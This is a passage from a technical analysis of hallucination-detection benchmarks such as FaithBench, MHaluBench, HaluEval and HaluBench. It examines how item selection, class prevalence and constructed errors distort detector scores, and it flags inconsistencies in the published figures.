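Most of the errors were missed hallucinations. True-NLI had a balanced accuracy of 51.0% and a macro F1 of 28.5%, close to the 50% and about 25% that a detector would get on this set if it flagged no summaries.

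RAGAS fell to 50.0% when the team scored it on individual sentences, while most other detectors improved. It seems to have often classified summaries correctly without finding the sentence that was wrong. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, which counted any sentence that RAGAS had not explicitly checked as passed.

### How the selection affects the scores

If a benchmark keeps only the items on which two detectors disagree, their average accuracy is always 50%, the same as guessing, however good the detectors are and whatever labels people give the items. One detector is right and the other is wrong on every item, so if one scores 55%, the other scores 45%. Their balanced accuracy also averages 50%, because exactly one of them flags each item, so their sensitivities add up to 100%, and so do their specificities.

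With five detectors the constraint is looser. Between one and four of them are right on any disputed summary, so their average accuracy on those summaries could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. FaithBench also includes up to three undisputed summaries per passage. The selection therefore did not force the five detectors down to chance, but it did remove most of the summaries that all five got right, which would have raised their scores. An earlier version of the paper, *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), has 660 summaries and gives scores for all five detectors, with an average balanced accuracy of 51.5%.

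A detector that wasn't used to select the summaries can score anything up to 100%. Suppose A, B and a third detector, C, are each right on 80% of ordinary summaries, and their errors are independent. A and B are both right on 64% of the summaries, both wrong on 4%, and disagree on 32%. On the summaries where they disagree, A and B average 50%, while C still gets 80%. C would therefore score 30 points higher on the benchmark, even though all three are equally good. If C made the same errors as A, it would also score 50%.

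The actual results look more like shared errors. The three classifiers that helped select the passages have an average balanced accuracy of 51.9%. The other seven, including two other versions of HHEM, have an average of 52.1%. The selection rule does not apply to those seven, so something else must be keeping their scores low. Classifiers of this type may fail on the same kinds of summary, or the labels may be too uncertain for any detector to match closely.

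FaithBench uses passages on which detectors disagreed about most of the summaries, and this selection also inflates the generators' hallucination rates. GPT-4o hallucinated in 53% of its FaithBench summaries, compared with 1.5% on Vectara's August 2025 leaderboard, so the FaithBench figure is not a good estimate of its rate in ordinary use.

However, the labels set a minimum hallucination rate for the old leaderboard's articles. The collection had about 1,000 articles, and annotators found unwanted hallucinations in 30 of GPT-4o's 75 summaries. Even if GPT-4o made no errors on the other articles, its overall rate would be about 3%, twice what the leaderboard reported. If the leaderboard was still using the same summaries in 2025, its detector missed at least half of GPT-4o's errors.

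### FaithJudge

FaithJudge, the LLM judge that Tamber and colleagues built, relies on the FaithBench labels. When it judges a summary, its prompt includes the nine other summaries of the same article, with their labels. With OpenAI's o3-mini-high as the judge, it reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0%. Without the labelled examples, the same model reached 68.8%, the best result of any detector that didn't use them. The examples made the judge notably more sensitive and slightly less specific.

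FaithJudge has an advantage over other detectors because it is given labelled summaries of the same article. If several generators make the same mistake about an article, as they might with the two *Hourglasses*, these examples nearly give the judge the answer. That is acceptable for a leaderboard, where new generators summarize the same articles. But FaithJudge cannot check a summary of a new article until people have labelled other summaries of it.

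Tamber's team also used an easier version of the test. They gave each summary the most severe label that a majority of its annotators supported, then dropped the questionable and benign summaries, which left 599. They published FaithJudge's verdicts on all 750, so it is possible to score the same verdicts under other rules:

| Counted as hallucinated | Counted as sound | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
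|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | Consistent | 81% | 87% | 84% |
| Unwanted, questionable | Benign, consistent | 78% | 79% | 78% |
| Unwanted, questionable, benign | Consistent | 72% | 87% | 79% |
| Unwanted | All others | 81% | 72% | 77% |

The second row groups the labels as the original paper did. FaithJudge's 84% is about 22 points above the original paper's best score, and about six of those points come from leaving out the borderline summaries.

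Changes like these can reverse a comparison. Bao's team found that GPT-4o did worse as a judge with a step-by-step prompt from Google's FACTS Grounding (52.2%) than with a simpler one (56.2%), and suggested that reasoning misleads models. Tamber's team used different labels and a different variant of the FACTS prompt, and GPT-4o did better with the FACTS prompt (65.9%) than with the simpler one (62.5%), which makes that explanation less convincing.

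### Other detectors since 2025

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, trained a detector on about 90,000 synthetic examples, whose errors GPT-4o had inserted into correct text. The detector was not used to select FaithBench's examples, but its best version still had a balanced accuracy of only 57.7% on them. On summaries from HaluEval, whose errors ChatGPT was instructed to write, the same version had an accuracy of 84.6%. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic errors don't capture the full variety of natural ones, which may explain part of the gap.

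Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, think the labels are part of the problem. They consider the definitions of "benign" and "questionable" too vague to apply consistently, and list cases they believe the annotators got wrong. One of the articles reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus won a green jacket in 1963, and a summary says he won the Masters Tournament. Someone who knows that the Masters winner receives a green jacket would call this supported, but others would call it an addition.

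Their solution is a category called Out-Dependent, for sentences that follow from the document only when combined with outside knowledge. Annotators who use it have to cite a web page that supplies the missing knowledge. Ding and colleagues discarded the old FaithBench labels, added summaries by GPT-5 and two other newer models, and labelled 2,044 sentences. About 9% were Out-Dependent and 15% were unfaithful. For GPT-5, 6% of sentences were unfaithful, but this per-sentence rate is not comparable with FaithBench's rates per summary.

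On the sentences with clear labels, GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 82.5% as a detector, and 83.6% when it could search the web pages that the annotators had saved. MiniCheck 7B, a smaller model trained for the task, got 60.8%. GPT-5 is probably a better detector than the judges of 2024, but its score may be somewhat too high. The team had five language models, including GPT-5, check the new labels, and people reviewed a label whenever any of the five disagreed with it. The final labels may therefore be biased towards GPT-5's judgments.

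Researchers were still using the original labels in October 2026. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) used them to check an automatic method for testing LLM judges. The method changes a text in a way that should have a known effect on a judge's score, then checks whether it does. For instance, adding a belittling sentence to a neutral text should not lower its toxicity score. Ludwick and Hsiao ranked 11 judge models by their results on faithfulness tests of this kind and compared that ranking with the models' ranking on FaithBench. The rank correlation was 0.85, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was 0.10 for an older tool that makes the same fixed set of changes for every judge. The two rankings agree even though Ludwick and Hsiao generated their tests from different texts, taken from AggreFact and TofuEval.

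## MHaluBench: what a balanced test set balances

About two-thirds of the summaries in FaithBench count as hallucinated, because its builders sought out difficult ones. Chen and colleagues describe their test set, MHaluBench, as balanced. A test set can be balanced in several ways, and MHaluBench is balanced in only some of them.

MHaluBench dates from February 2024 and covers pictures as well as text. Chen's team calls it a meta-evaluation benchmark. It has 200 image captions, 200 answers to questions about images, and 220 images generated from written prompts (200 in the first version of the paper). The captions and answers come from the open models mPLUG, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, and the generated images come from OpenAI's DALL-E 3. The team took the image prompts from two existing test sets and had ChatGPT add more objects, attributes and facts, which gave DALL-E 3 more to get wrong.

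For a caption, the picture is the source and the text is the output. For a generated image, these roles are reversed, so the detector has to decide whether the picture shows what the prompt describes. One prompt describes a car with "Travel Around the World" written on its side. DALL-E 3's lettering includes "YOURD" and "WORRLD", so the claim about the lettering counts as hallucinated.

ChatGPT split each text into segments, and each segment into claims. Three annotators with graduate-level qualifications labelled the claims. On a random sample of 100, their agreement (Fleiss's kappa) was 0.855, higher than for any of the summary datasets that Laban's team pooled. A segment counts as hallucinated if any of its claims is, and a response if any of its segments is.

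Chen and colleagues compare MHaluBench with six earlier benchmarks, three that contain only text and three that cover only descriptions of images. Each of the six has labels for a single unit, such as the sentence or the whole response. MHaluBench is the only one of the seven that includes generated images, and the only one with labels at three levels.

### Classes, tasks, generators and error types

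A test set can balance hallucinated items against sound ones, or it can balance tasks, generators or types of error. Chen and colleagues use "balanced" to mean balanced across tasks, with nearly equal shares of captions, answers and generated images.

Their detector results also reveal the balance between hallucinated and sound items. Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the prevalence p:

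accuracy = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × specificity

On claims from captions and answers, Google's Gemini had a sensitivity of 42.15%, a specificity of 89.48% and an accuracy of 63.34%. The only prevalence that fits these figures is 55%. The same calculation gives the other shares:

| Share hallucinated | Claims | Segments |
|---|---|---|
| Captions and answers | 55% | 68% |
| Generated images | 49% | 72% |

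MHaluBench is close to balanced for a detector that judges claims, but not for one that judges segments. A segment counts as hallucinated if even one of its claims is, so the share of hallucinated items is higher among segments than among claims. For the same reason, a benchmark with several claims per response will usually be balanced at no more than one level.

MHaluBench doesn't balance generators across tasks. The text comes from three models, but all the generated images come from DALL-E 3. If a detector does better on generated images than on captions, the task may be easier, or DALL-E 3's mistakes may be easier to see.

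The team also didn't set quotas for the four types of error it labels: wrong objects, wrong attributes (such as color or position), misread writing in the picture, and false facts about the world. The mix matters because detectors have different strengths. The team's own detector, UniHD, gives a language model tools, including an object finder, a text reader and a web search. It did better than the same model without tools on writing and facts, but barely better on attributes. Its lead would shrink on a test set with more attribute errors and grow on one with more writing errors.

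### One detector at two prevalences

The balance between hallucinated and sound items has the largest effect on the usual scores. Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 judges two sets of 2,000 items each. Half of the items in the first set are hallucinated, compared with only 6.5% in the second.

| | 50% hallucinated | 6.5% hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 800 | 104 |
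| Misses | 200 | 26 |
| False alarms | 100 | 187 |
| Correct passes | 900 | 1,683 |
| Precision | 89% | 36% |
| F1 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 89% |
| Balanced accuracy | 85% | 85% |

The detector catches the same share of hallucinations in both sets and wrongly flags the same share of sound items, so its balanced accuracy stays the same. Its F1 falls from 0.84 to 0.49 because the second set has more sound items to flag by mistake and fewer hallucinations to find. Its accuracy goes up, but is still below the 93.5% that a detector would get on the second set by never flagging anything.

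F1 has a trivial baseline of its own, which is to flag everything. This catches every hallucination, so sensitivity is 1. The share of flagged items that are hallucinated is the prevalence, so precision is p. Putting both into the formula for F1 gives:

F1 = 2 × p × 1 / (p + 1) = 2p / (1 + p)

That is 0.67 on the first set and 0.12 on the second. An F1 of 0.65 would therefore be very good on the second set but slightly below the 0.67 baseline on the balanced one.

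The baseline also sets a minimum for sensitivity. A detector that never raises a false alarm has a precision of 1, so its F1 is 2s/(1 + s), where s is its sensitivity. This is the baseline formula with s in place of p, so a detector whose sensitivity is lower than the prevalence gets a lower F1 than flagging everything, even if it raises no false alarms.

### Detector results on MHaluBench

In the 2024 results on MHaluBench, Gemini, prompted without examples, caught 48% of the hallucinated segments in captions and answers. Its F1 was 62%. Because 68% of the segments were hallucinated, flagging every segment would have scored 81%. Gemini still did better than chance, with a balanced accuracy of 68%.

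Chen and colleagues mainly report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. A detector that flags everything scores zero on the class without hallucinations, so its macro F1 on those segments is about 41%, compared with Gemini's 60%. Macro F1 still varies with the share of hallucinated items, but it doesn't reward flagging everything.

The team's EasyDetect repository, *An Easy-to-Use Multimodal Hallucination Detection Framework for MLLMs* (2023), lists macro F1 on claims as of spring 2024. GPT-4V was OpenAI's model for images at the time, and HalDet is a version of LLaVA that the team trained as a detector.

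| Detector | Captions and answers | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, no examples | 75.0 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4V, two examples | 79.1 | 80.7 |
| HalDet, 7B | 74.4 | 66.6 |
| HalDet, 13B | 77.7 | 74.3 |
| UniHD with GPT-4V | 81.6 | 85.8 |

The tools added 2.5 points for captions and answers and 5.1 points for generated images. HalDet nearly matched GPT-4V on text but fell well behind on generated images. A benchmark of captions alone would not have shown this difference.

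In *ZINA*, Wada, Matsuda and colleagues (2025) tested a newer detector on the captions and answers. It reached a macro F1 of 85.8 on segments, compared with 81.7 for UniHD. The claim-level results in their table are less reliable. The two GPT-4V rows listed under claims imply a prevalence of 68%, the share for segments, and the repository's figures confirm that the claim and segment rows are swapped. In ZINA's own claim-level row, the precision, recall and F1 are identical for hallucinated and sound claims, which is probably a copying error.

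Chen's team then used UniHD to measure hallucination rates in a small benchmark. They gave several generators 20 prompts from each task and had UniHD, running on GPT-4V, count the hallucinated claims. GPT-4V had the lowest rate in most conditions, but it was grading its own output, and UniHD made enough errors to distort the rates. On claims from captions and answers, UniHD had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 78%, so even a generator that made no mistakes would get a rate of about 22%. The team reports that the ranking generally agreed with established leaderboards and human evaluation.

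### Balancing faithfulness and factuality

A test set with equal numbers of hallucinated and sound items can still be lopsided if almost all the hallucinations are of one kind. The BBC summaries that Maynez's team labelled are lopsided in this way. In *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) removed the summaries with inconsistent labels, and 92% of the rest were both unsupported and false. A judge that labelled every remaining summary unsupported and false would be right on 92% of them without having to recognize a statement that is true but unsupported.

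They built FHSumBench to test that distinction. It has 1,336 news summaries in three groups, each 31% to 37% of the total: sound summaries, summaries with a true but unsupported addition, and summaries with a false one. A program makes the additions by finding a name in a correct summary and attaching a short description from Wikidata, a public database. For instance, adding "a city of the United Kingdom" to a mention of Belfast makes the summary unfaithful but factual, while adding "a city in America" makes it both unfaithful and false. The fourth combination, faithful but false, is missing because the team assumes that the articles are accurate.

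GPT-4o scored a macro F1 of 0.46 over the three groups, compared with 0.32 for random guessing. The best method, which let GPT-4o look up evidence in the article and then in a knowledge base, reached 0.50. Of 30 GPT-4o mistakes that the team read, 19 were additions that it had accepted as sound, either because they matched its background knowledge or because it treated the article as supporting them. This weakness would have little effect on scores in a test set where 92% of the items are false.

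Every addition in FHSumBench is a description placed right after a name, though. Qi, Cao and colleagues warn that a detector trained to recognize this pattern would do well on the benchmark without being any better at finding ordinary errors.

### OmniHallu-Bench: quotas for six tasks

By 2026 the design had grown a great deal. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OmniHallu*, introduced OmniHallu-Bench, with 10,000 samples and six tasks: describing images, video and audio, and generating each of them from text. They set a share for almost everything:

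| Property | Shares |
|---|---|
| Direction | 60% describing, 40% generating |
| Medium | 50% image, 30% video, 20% audio |
| Error type | 35% object, 25% attribute, 25% event, 15% relation |

The hallucination rate is 42.8% overall, 39.2% for descriptions and 48.1% for generated media. Each task has at least two generators. Those for text-to-image generation are DALL-E 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Midjourney v6.

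These shares are fixed but not equal. A score pooled over all samples would depend mostly on images, where detectors do best, so the results for each task are more useful. The team's detector splits the output into claims, has several specialist models vote on each one, and gives the votes to a language model for a final decision. These are its macro F1 scores with two different models making that decision:

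| Task | With GPT-5.2 | With GPT-4.1 | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image to text | 83.0 | 78.4 | 78.9 |
| Text to image | 81.8 | 76.8 | 78.5 |
| Video to text | 77.1 | 71.8 | 70.1 |
| Text to video | 75.6 | 69.9 | 68.4 |
| Audio to text | 74.1 | 67.6 | 66.3 |
| Text to audio | 73.4 | 67.2 | 65.3 |

The best earlier method on the two image tasks is UniHD with GPT-4.1, and it beats the new detector when both use that model. The new detector's lead on images therefore seems to come from GPT-5.2. On video and audio, where UniHD doesn't work, the new detector has a small advantage even with GPT-4.1.

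Chen and colleagues found that hallucinations were clearly easier to detect in generated images than in captions, and thought this was because prompts are more orderly than descriptions of real photographs. The advantage disappears on OmniHallu-Bench, so it may have had more to do with DALL-E 3. This is only a guess, because the detectors and captions also changed.

Differences of a point or less in these results deserve little weight, because some of the published figures are inconsistent. Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, so it must lie between them. On all four video and audio tasks, though, the published accuracy of the team's own detector is higher than both. For video descriptions, accuracy is 77.0%, sensitivity is 75.4% and specificity is 76.9%. At least one of these figures must be wrong or come from a different set of verdicts.

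The selection also makes the test easier. Yang and colleagues kept a sample only if all three annotators agreed, which removed 24.3% of the original samples. The removed samples were presumably the hardest to judge, and a detector in use would have to classify similar ones.

Quotas for error types have a similar drawback: they ensure that rare types appear often enough to score, but the overall score then reflects a mix that the builders chose. Wada and colleagues had people mark errors in captions by GPT-4o and two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, and relation errors, such as putting a cup on the wrong side of a plate, made up 7% to 11% of them. In OmniHallu-Bench, the share is 15%, though the comparison is rough because the two taxonomies differ. Relations were the hardest type for OmniHallu's detector, so a larger share of them would lower its overall score.

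### Ways to balance the classes, and their costs

The usual reason for balancing hallucinated and sound items is that labels are expensive. Suppose a team can afford 400 labels, and the detector's true sensitivity is 80%. If 200 of the items are hallucinated, the estimate of sensitivity has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. At a prevalence of 6.5%, only 26 items would be hallucinated and the margin would be about 15 points, too wide to tell most detectors apart.

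The simplest way to balance a test set is to label ordinary outputs and discard sound ones until the classes match. This saves no labeling work, because most of the effort goes into finding the hallucinations. At 6.5% prevalence, people have to read about 15 outputs to find one. Balancing the set of 2,000 items from the earlier example would mean throwing away 1,740 finished labels. The estimate of sensitivity would be no better, since it would use the same 130 hallucinated items, and the margin of error on the false-alarm rate would grow from about 1.4 points to 5. Discarding items loses information, so it makes sense only if running the detectors is expensive.

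A team can avoid most of this reading by collecting outputs that are likely to be wrong. FaithBench selected passages on which detectors disagreed, and MHaluBench used weak generators and elaborate prompts to similar effect. The same number of labels then yields more errors, and the errors are still natural. But they come from particular models under particular conditions, and a detector's sensitivity to MiniGPT-4's mistakes may be a poor guide to its sensitivity to those of a much better model. Selection can also change specificity if the correct items that come with a difficult prompt are unusually hard to verify.

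Constructing the errors gives complete control over their proportions and requires almost no labeling work. FHSumBench, for example, needed no new annotators. But constructed errors may not resemble real ones, an objection that *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM–Human Interactions* (2025) raises against most detection benchmarks. Wada's team could compare natural errors with ones that OpenAI's o3-mini inserted, at their request, into captions that people had found to be free of errors. Attribute errors made up 31% of the natural mistakes but only 16% of the inserted ones, while false facts rose from 5% to 10% and misread writing from 3% to 8%. Wada and colleagues consider the two distributions similar overall. That may be close enough for training a detector, but in an overall test score, attribute errors would have about half their natural weight.

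The remaining option is to keep the original proportions and use a score that doesn't depend on them. Laban and colleagues did this in SummaC with balanced accuracy, and used AUROC as a second measure. LLM-AggreFact, a later collection of labelled datasets, does the same. This approach uses every label, and the set still shows how common hallucinations were in the original outputs. The drawback is that annotators may have to read many outputs to find enough examples of the rarer class. *HalDec-Bench* (2026), a set of image captions, has 87,500 correct sentences and 16,800 incorrect ones, because most of its captioning models are right more than 90% of the time.

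SummaC also balances its six datasets by averaging over them, so each counts equally whatever its size. This average can hide large differences between datasets. The best detector in the original paper averaged 74.4%, but its scores ranged from 62.7% to 89.5%. Another detector, FactCC-CLS, did well on the dataset that shares its name and came close to last on two others. Balanced accuracy removes the effect of prevalence, but the datasets still differ in how hard their errors are to find.

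### Precision in use

Someone who runs a detector on real output usually wants to know its precision, and a balanced test set gives a misleading answer. In terms of prevalence p, sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f:

precision = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

The detector in the earlier example has a precision of 89% when half the items are hallucinated, 36% when 6.5% are, and 7% when 1% are. To reach 80% precision when 6.5% of items are hallucinated, with the same sensitivity, it would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to about 1.4%.

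UniHD's precision on MHaluBench's captions and answers was 82.5%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, its precision would be about 21% on text where 6.5% of the claims are hallucinated, so roughly four out of five flags would be false alarms. This estimate assumes that the hallucinated and sound claims are as easy to judge as those in the test set. A better generator may hallucinate less often, and the detector may catch a smaller share of its hallucinations.

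The better detector on a balanced set may also be the worse one in use. Suppose a second detector is more cautious, with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02:

| | Sensitivity 0.8, false alarms 0.1 | Sensitivity 0.6, false alarms 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 85% | 79% |
| F1 at 50% prevalence | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| F1 at 6.5% prevalence | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Precision at 6.5% prevalence | 36% | 68% |

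The first detector scores higher on the balanced set and has higher balanced accuracy at any prevalence. In 2,000 outputs with 130 hallucinations, it finds 104 and raises 187 false alarms, while the cautious detector finds 78 and raises about 37. A hospital checking patient summaries might accept the extra false alarms to catch 26 more errors, but a company that pays people to review every flag might not. If a benchmark publishes sensitivity and specificity separately, both can work out which detector suits them at their own prevalence.

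## HaluEval: errors written on purpose and the shortcuts they leave

The most direct way to balance a test set is to take correct text and write a wrong version of each item. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) did this in *HaluEval* for 30,000 items from existing datasets (10,000 each of questions with answers, dialogue replies and news summaries). They had ChatGPT write the hallucinated versions.

### How ChatGPT wrote the errors

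HaluEval gave ChatGPT each question with its right answer and a passage of background knowledge, and prompted it to write an answer that sounds plausible but is false. The prompt described four ways to do so: contradict the passage, misunderstand the question, answer too generally or too specifically, or reason badly from the passage. In one of the prompt's examples, the question is which highway gives access to Zilpo Road and is also known as the Midland Trail. The right answer is "U.S. Highway 60" and the hallucinated one is "U.S. Highway 70".

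ChatGPT wrote two wrong answers to each question in response to two styles of prompt. Li's team then showed it examples in which a right answer beat a wrong one and asked it to choose the better of its own two answers. Since both were meant to be wrong, the team expected ChatGPT to pick the more convincing one, and they kept its choice.

This procedure gives exactly one hallucinated item for every sound one, and no one has to read them. The benchmark also has 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses, which did need human labels. Three people labelled each response, making 15,000 judgements in total, and found 977 hallucinated responses (19.5%). At that rate, finding 30,000 natural hallucinations would take about 150,000 responses and 460,000 judgements. It would probably take more, because the team had picked queries on which ChatGPT's answers varied the most.

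The balance also makes the scores easier to interpret. On the 5,000 natural responses, the best of the 11 models that Li's team tested as judges was 80.42% accurate, while a detector that never flagged anything would score 80.46%. Llama 2, Falcon and Vicuna scored between 19% and 20.5%, about what a detector would get by flagging everything. On the constructed items, either strategy would score 50%, and ChatGPT scored 62.6% on answers, 72.4% on dialogue and 58.5% on summaries.

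A team that constructs errors can also choose which types to include, but it then has to keep track of them. Li and colleagues report that ChatGPT failed to recognize 3,106 hallucinated summaries of the first type they list, but they count only 2,614 of that type in the whole benchmark. Either at least one of these counts is wrong or the two lists put the types in a different order.

### How both labels can be wrong

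The label "hallucinated" depends on ChatGPT having followed its instructions. The riskiest instruction is to answer too generally or too specifically. If a question asks which city a building is in and the answer names the country, the answer is unhelpful but true. This type accounts for 5,102 of the 10,000 answers labeled hallucinated, if the published counts follow the order of the prompt. Some of them may be correct but mislabeled.

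The label "sound" relies on the original dataset being right, and one of the team's own example prompts shows how it can be wrong. The document is about a neglected chameleon found at Marl Park, and it never mentions Cardiff. The hallucinated summary says the animal was found in a Cardiff park, but the "right" summary says it was found in Cardiff Bay, which the document doesn't support either. The BBC journalists' summaries have the same problem. A detector that applied strict faithfulness would flag both summaries, and the benchmark would count the flag on the "right" one as a false alarm.

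Li and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the items depends on how well ChatGPT followed complex instructions, and that the items still need quality control. Label errors should also limit the score of a detector that relies only on whether each item contains a hallucination. If 5% of the labels in each class were wrong, a detector that judged every item correctly would have a balanced accuracy of 95%. To score much higher, a detector would have to use traces of how the items were made. HaluEval's label error rate is unknown, but near-perfect scores on it are suspect. One fine-tuned detector scores 0.996 on HaluEval and below 0.7 on the natural errors in TRIVIA+, a benchmark of long documents.

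### PARALLAX and its text-only control

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) argue that much of the reported progress in hallucination detection comes from flaws in how researchers build benchmarks. They tested 22 detection methods, most of which use a model's activations or word probabilities, on six labelled datasets. They ran all 22 with Llama-3.3-70B, and four of them with 11 other open models on two of the datasets.

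They divide the corpora into two groups. In the "teacher-forced" group, the prompt contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer. This group includes HaluEval, MedHallu (medical questions), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and a set of legal questions. In the "live-generation" group, the model answers freely and its answer is labeled afterwards. This group consists of HaluBench and RAGTruth (where people marked the exact words that were wrong).

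Their control, TxtEmb, uses only the text of the answers. It turns each answer into a list of word weights, in which rare words count for more, and measures the overlap between two lists with a cosine:

score = cos(weights of the hallucinated answer, weights of the reference answer)

TxtEmb, the control, has no access to the model's activations. If it can separate hallucinated answers from sound ones, then a detector can do so without having learned anything about hallucination. These are the AUROC values for TxtEmb and two probes, SAPLMA (2023) and Hussain and Kantarcioglu's DRIFT. Both probes are supervised, meaning they learn from labelled examples.

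| Corpus | TxtEmb | SAPLMA | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| MedHallu | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Legal questions | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| HaluBench | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| RAGTruth | none given | 0.46 | 0.47 |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that high scores on the teacher-forced corpora are mostly artifacts. They describe TxtEmb as at chance, about 0.50, on the two live-generation corpora, so they treat the probes' 0.91 on HaluBench as real detection. They write that every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, and they call it an unsolved benchmark for activation-based methods.

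Their detailed results contradict some of this. TxtEmb scores 0.77 on HaluBench, well above chance, and has no score on RAGTruth. Two other methods fall outside the stated range on RAGTruth. One, which measures how much activations vary between samples, scores 0.78, and the other, a probe called PRISM, scores 0.39. DRIFT's own score on HaluEval is 0.96 in the main results, 0.91 in a table meant to verify them, and 0.64 in a table of transfer between corpora.

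### One score for two answers

A more basic problem with TxtEmb's formula is that it gives one score to a pair of answers, but a detector has to label a single answer. For example, one HaluEval question is about the political party of the man who opened a building in 1972. The right answer is "Conservative" and the hallucinated one is "Labour Party". They have no words in common, so the cosine is 0 whichever answer the detector is judging.

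If both answers in every pair get the pair's score, the hallucinated and sound answers have the same set of scores. A random hallucinated answer is then as likely to outscore a random sound one as the reverse, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the formula as published cannot produce 0.98.

TxtEmb could separate the classes almost perfectly if it instead compared each answer separately with the reference. The sound answer is the reference, so its similarity would be 1, while "Labour Party" would get 0. But this separation would occur only because the control uses the correct answers, and it would show only that wrong answers differ from right ones. The same calculation would also give nearly perfect scores on any corpus that pairs a wrong answer with its reference, which doesn't fit the 0.71 on MedHallu. Hussain and Kantarcioglu do not explain how they got from the formula to a score for each answer,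 so the 0.98 is hard to interpret.

They flag a detector as exploiting an artifact if its AUROC is less than 0.05 above TxtEmb's. Even if TxtEmb were a valid control, this wouldn't justify the rule, because two methods can get the same score for different reasons. A person who looked up every answer would also score close to 0.98, without using any shortcut. A high score for a text-only control shows that the benchmark can't distinguish detectors that use the shortcut from those that don't. To find out whether a detector uses it, researchers have to remove the shortcut and see whether the detector's score falls.

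### Whether HaluEval puts both answers in the prompt

In HaluEval's own test, Li and colleagues randomly picked either the right or the hallucinated version of each item and showed the judge only that one. For questions, the prompt contained instructions, some examples, the question and a single answer.

In a separate experiment, the HaluEval team added the right answer to see whether the contrast would help. ChatGPT's accuracy on questions fell from 62.6% to 49.2%, and the team suggested that the similarity of the two answers had confused it. The diagram of the teacher-forced set-up in Hussain and Kantarcioglu shows a prompt followed by both answers, with one marked as correct and the other as a hallucination. They chose this format, which HaluEval makes easy by storing the two answers together. Other researchers may have made the same choice, which would invalidate their results for the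 same reason. But showing that a prompt that leaks the labels inflates scores does not show that earlier papers used one.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also ran DRIFT on freely generated answers to HaluEval's questions. Its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62, which they attribute to the leak. However, the rerun both removed the second answer from the prompt and replaced constructed errors with natural ones. Running DRIFT on HaluEval's original answers, one at a time, would separate the two effects.

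A benchmark that shows one answer at a time can still have shortcuts. The reference answers in HaluEval are often only a few words long, while ChatGPT, which wrote the wrong answers, tends to write full sentences. The prompt limited a wrong answer to about five words more than the right one, but ChatGPT did not always follow this limit. For example, one question asks which city two skyscrapers are in, and the background passage gives New York City. ChatGPT's wrong answer is a 13-word sentence that places them in Albany. A detector could flag that answer because it is a full sentence, without checking whether the city is correct.

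### Who wrote HaluBench's wrong answers

The probes' 0.91 on HaluBench counts as evidence of real detection only if HaluBench contains freely generated answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe it that way, with labels from an automatic judge. Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024), in *Lynx*, who built HaluBench, describe something quite different:

| Part of HaluBench | Items | Hallucinated | Source of the wrong answers |
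|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval questions | 10,000 | about half | ChatGPT, told to write errors |
| DROP, FinanceBench, COVID-QA and PubMedQA | 4,000 | 2,000 | GPT-4o, told to write errors |
| RAGTruth | 900 | 160 | models doing ordinary tasks |

Two-thirds of HaluBench comes from HaluEval. For the four datasets in the middle row, the team asked GPT-4o to change the right answer subtly so that it would be wrong but still look valid. One passage describes a football game in which the Chiefs kicked a 42-yard field goal and the Rams a 41-yard one. The altered answer to the question of which team scored the longest field goal is "Rams". People checked 50 items from each of these four datasets and agreed with 90% to 96% of the labels.

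Only 160 of the roughly 7,000 hallucinated answers, about 2%, are natural. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 250 hallucinated items, so a random draw would have included about five or six natural ones. The 0.91 therefore shows that a probe trained on constructed errors can recognize more constructed errors of the same kind. In most of HaluBench, people wrote the correct answers and ChatGPT or GPT-4o wrote the wrong ones, so a probe could also score well by learning to tell human writing from a model's.

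Nomic, which makes software for mapping text collections, independently mapped HaluBench's answers by similarity of meaning. The map also suggested that a very good classifier could use only the answer and ignore the question and the passage. Little of this effect can come from a classifier learning to recognize answers from RAGTruth, one of several datasets in HaluBench. RAGTruth answers are hallucinated less often, but they make up only 6% of the items, and most of the rest are split evenly between hallucinated and non-hallucinated answers.

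When Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained DRIFT on one corpus and tested it on another, most scores were near or below chance, but training on HaluEval and testing on HaluBench gave 0.73. They attribute the higher score to the two corpora belonging to the same group, although they had placed them in different groups. The overlap is a simpler explanation, since most of HaluBench comes from HaluEval.

### Probes outside their training data

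RAGTruth has natural errors, and probes do badly on it in PARALLAX. It has a shortcut too, as Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, showed. RAGTruth covers three tasks: answering questions, summarizing news, and describing a business from structured data. Models hallucinate far more on the business descriptions. For Llama-2-7B, the published precision and recall figures imply these counts in the test set:

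| Task | Hallucinated | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Business descriptions | 123 | 27 |
| Questions | 52 | 98 |
| Summaries | 51 | 99 |

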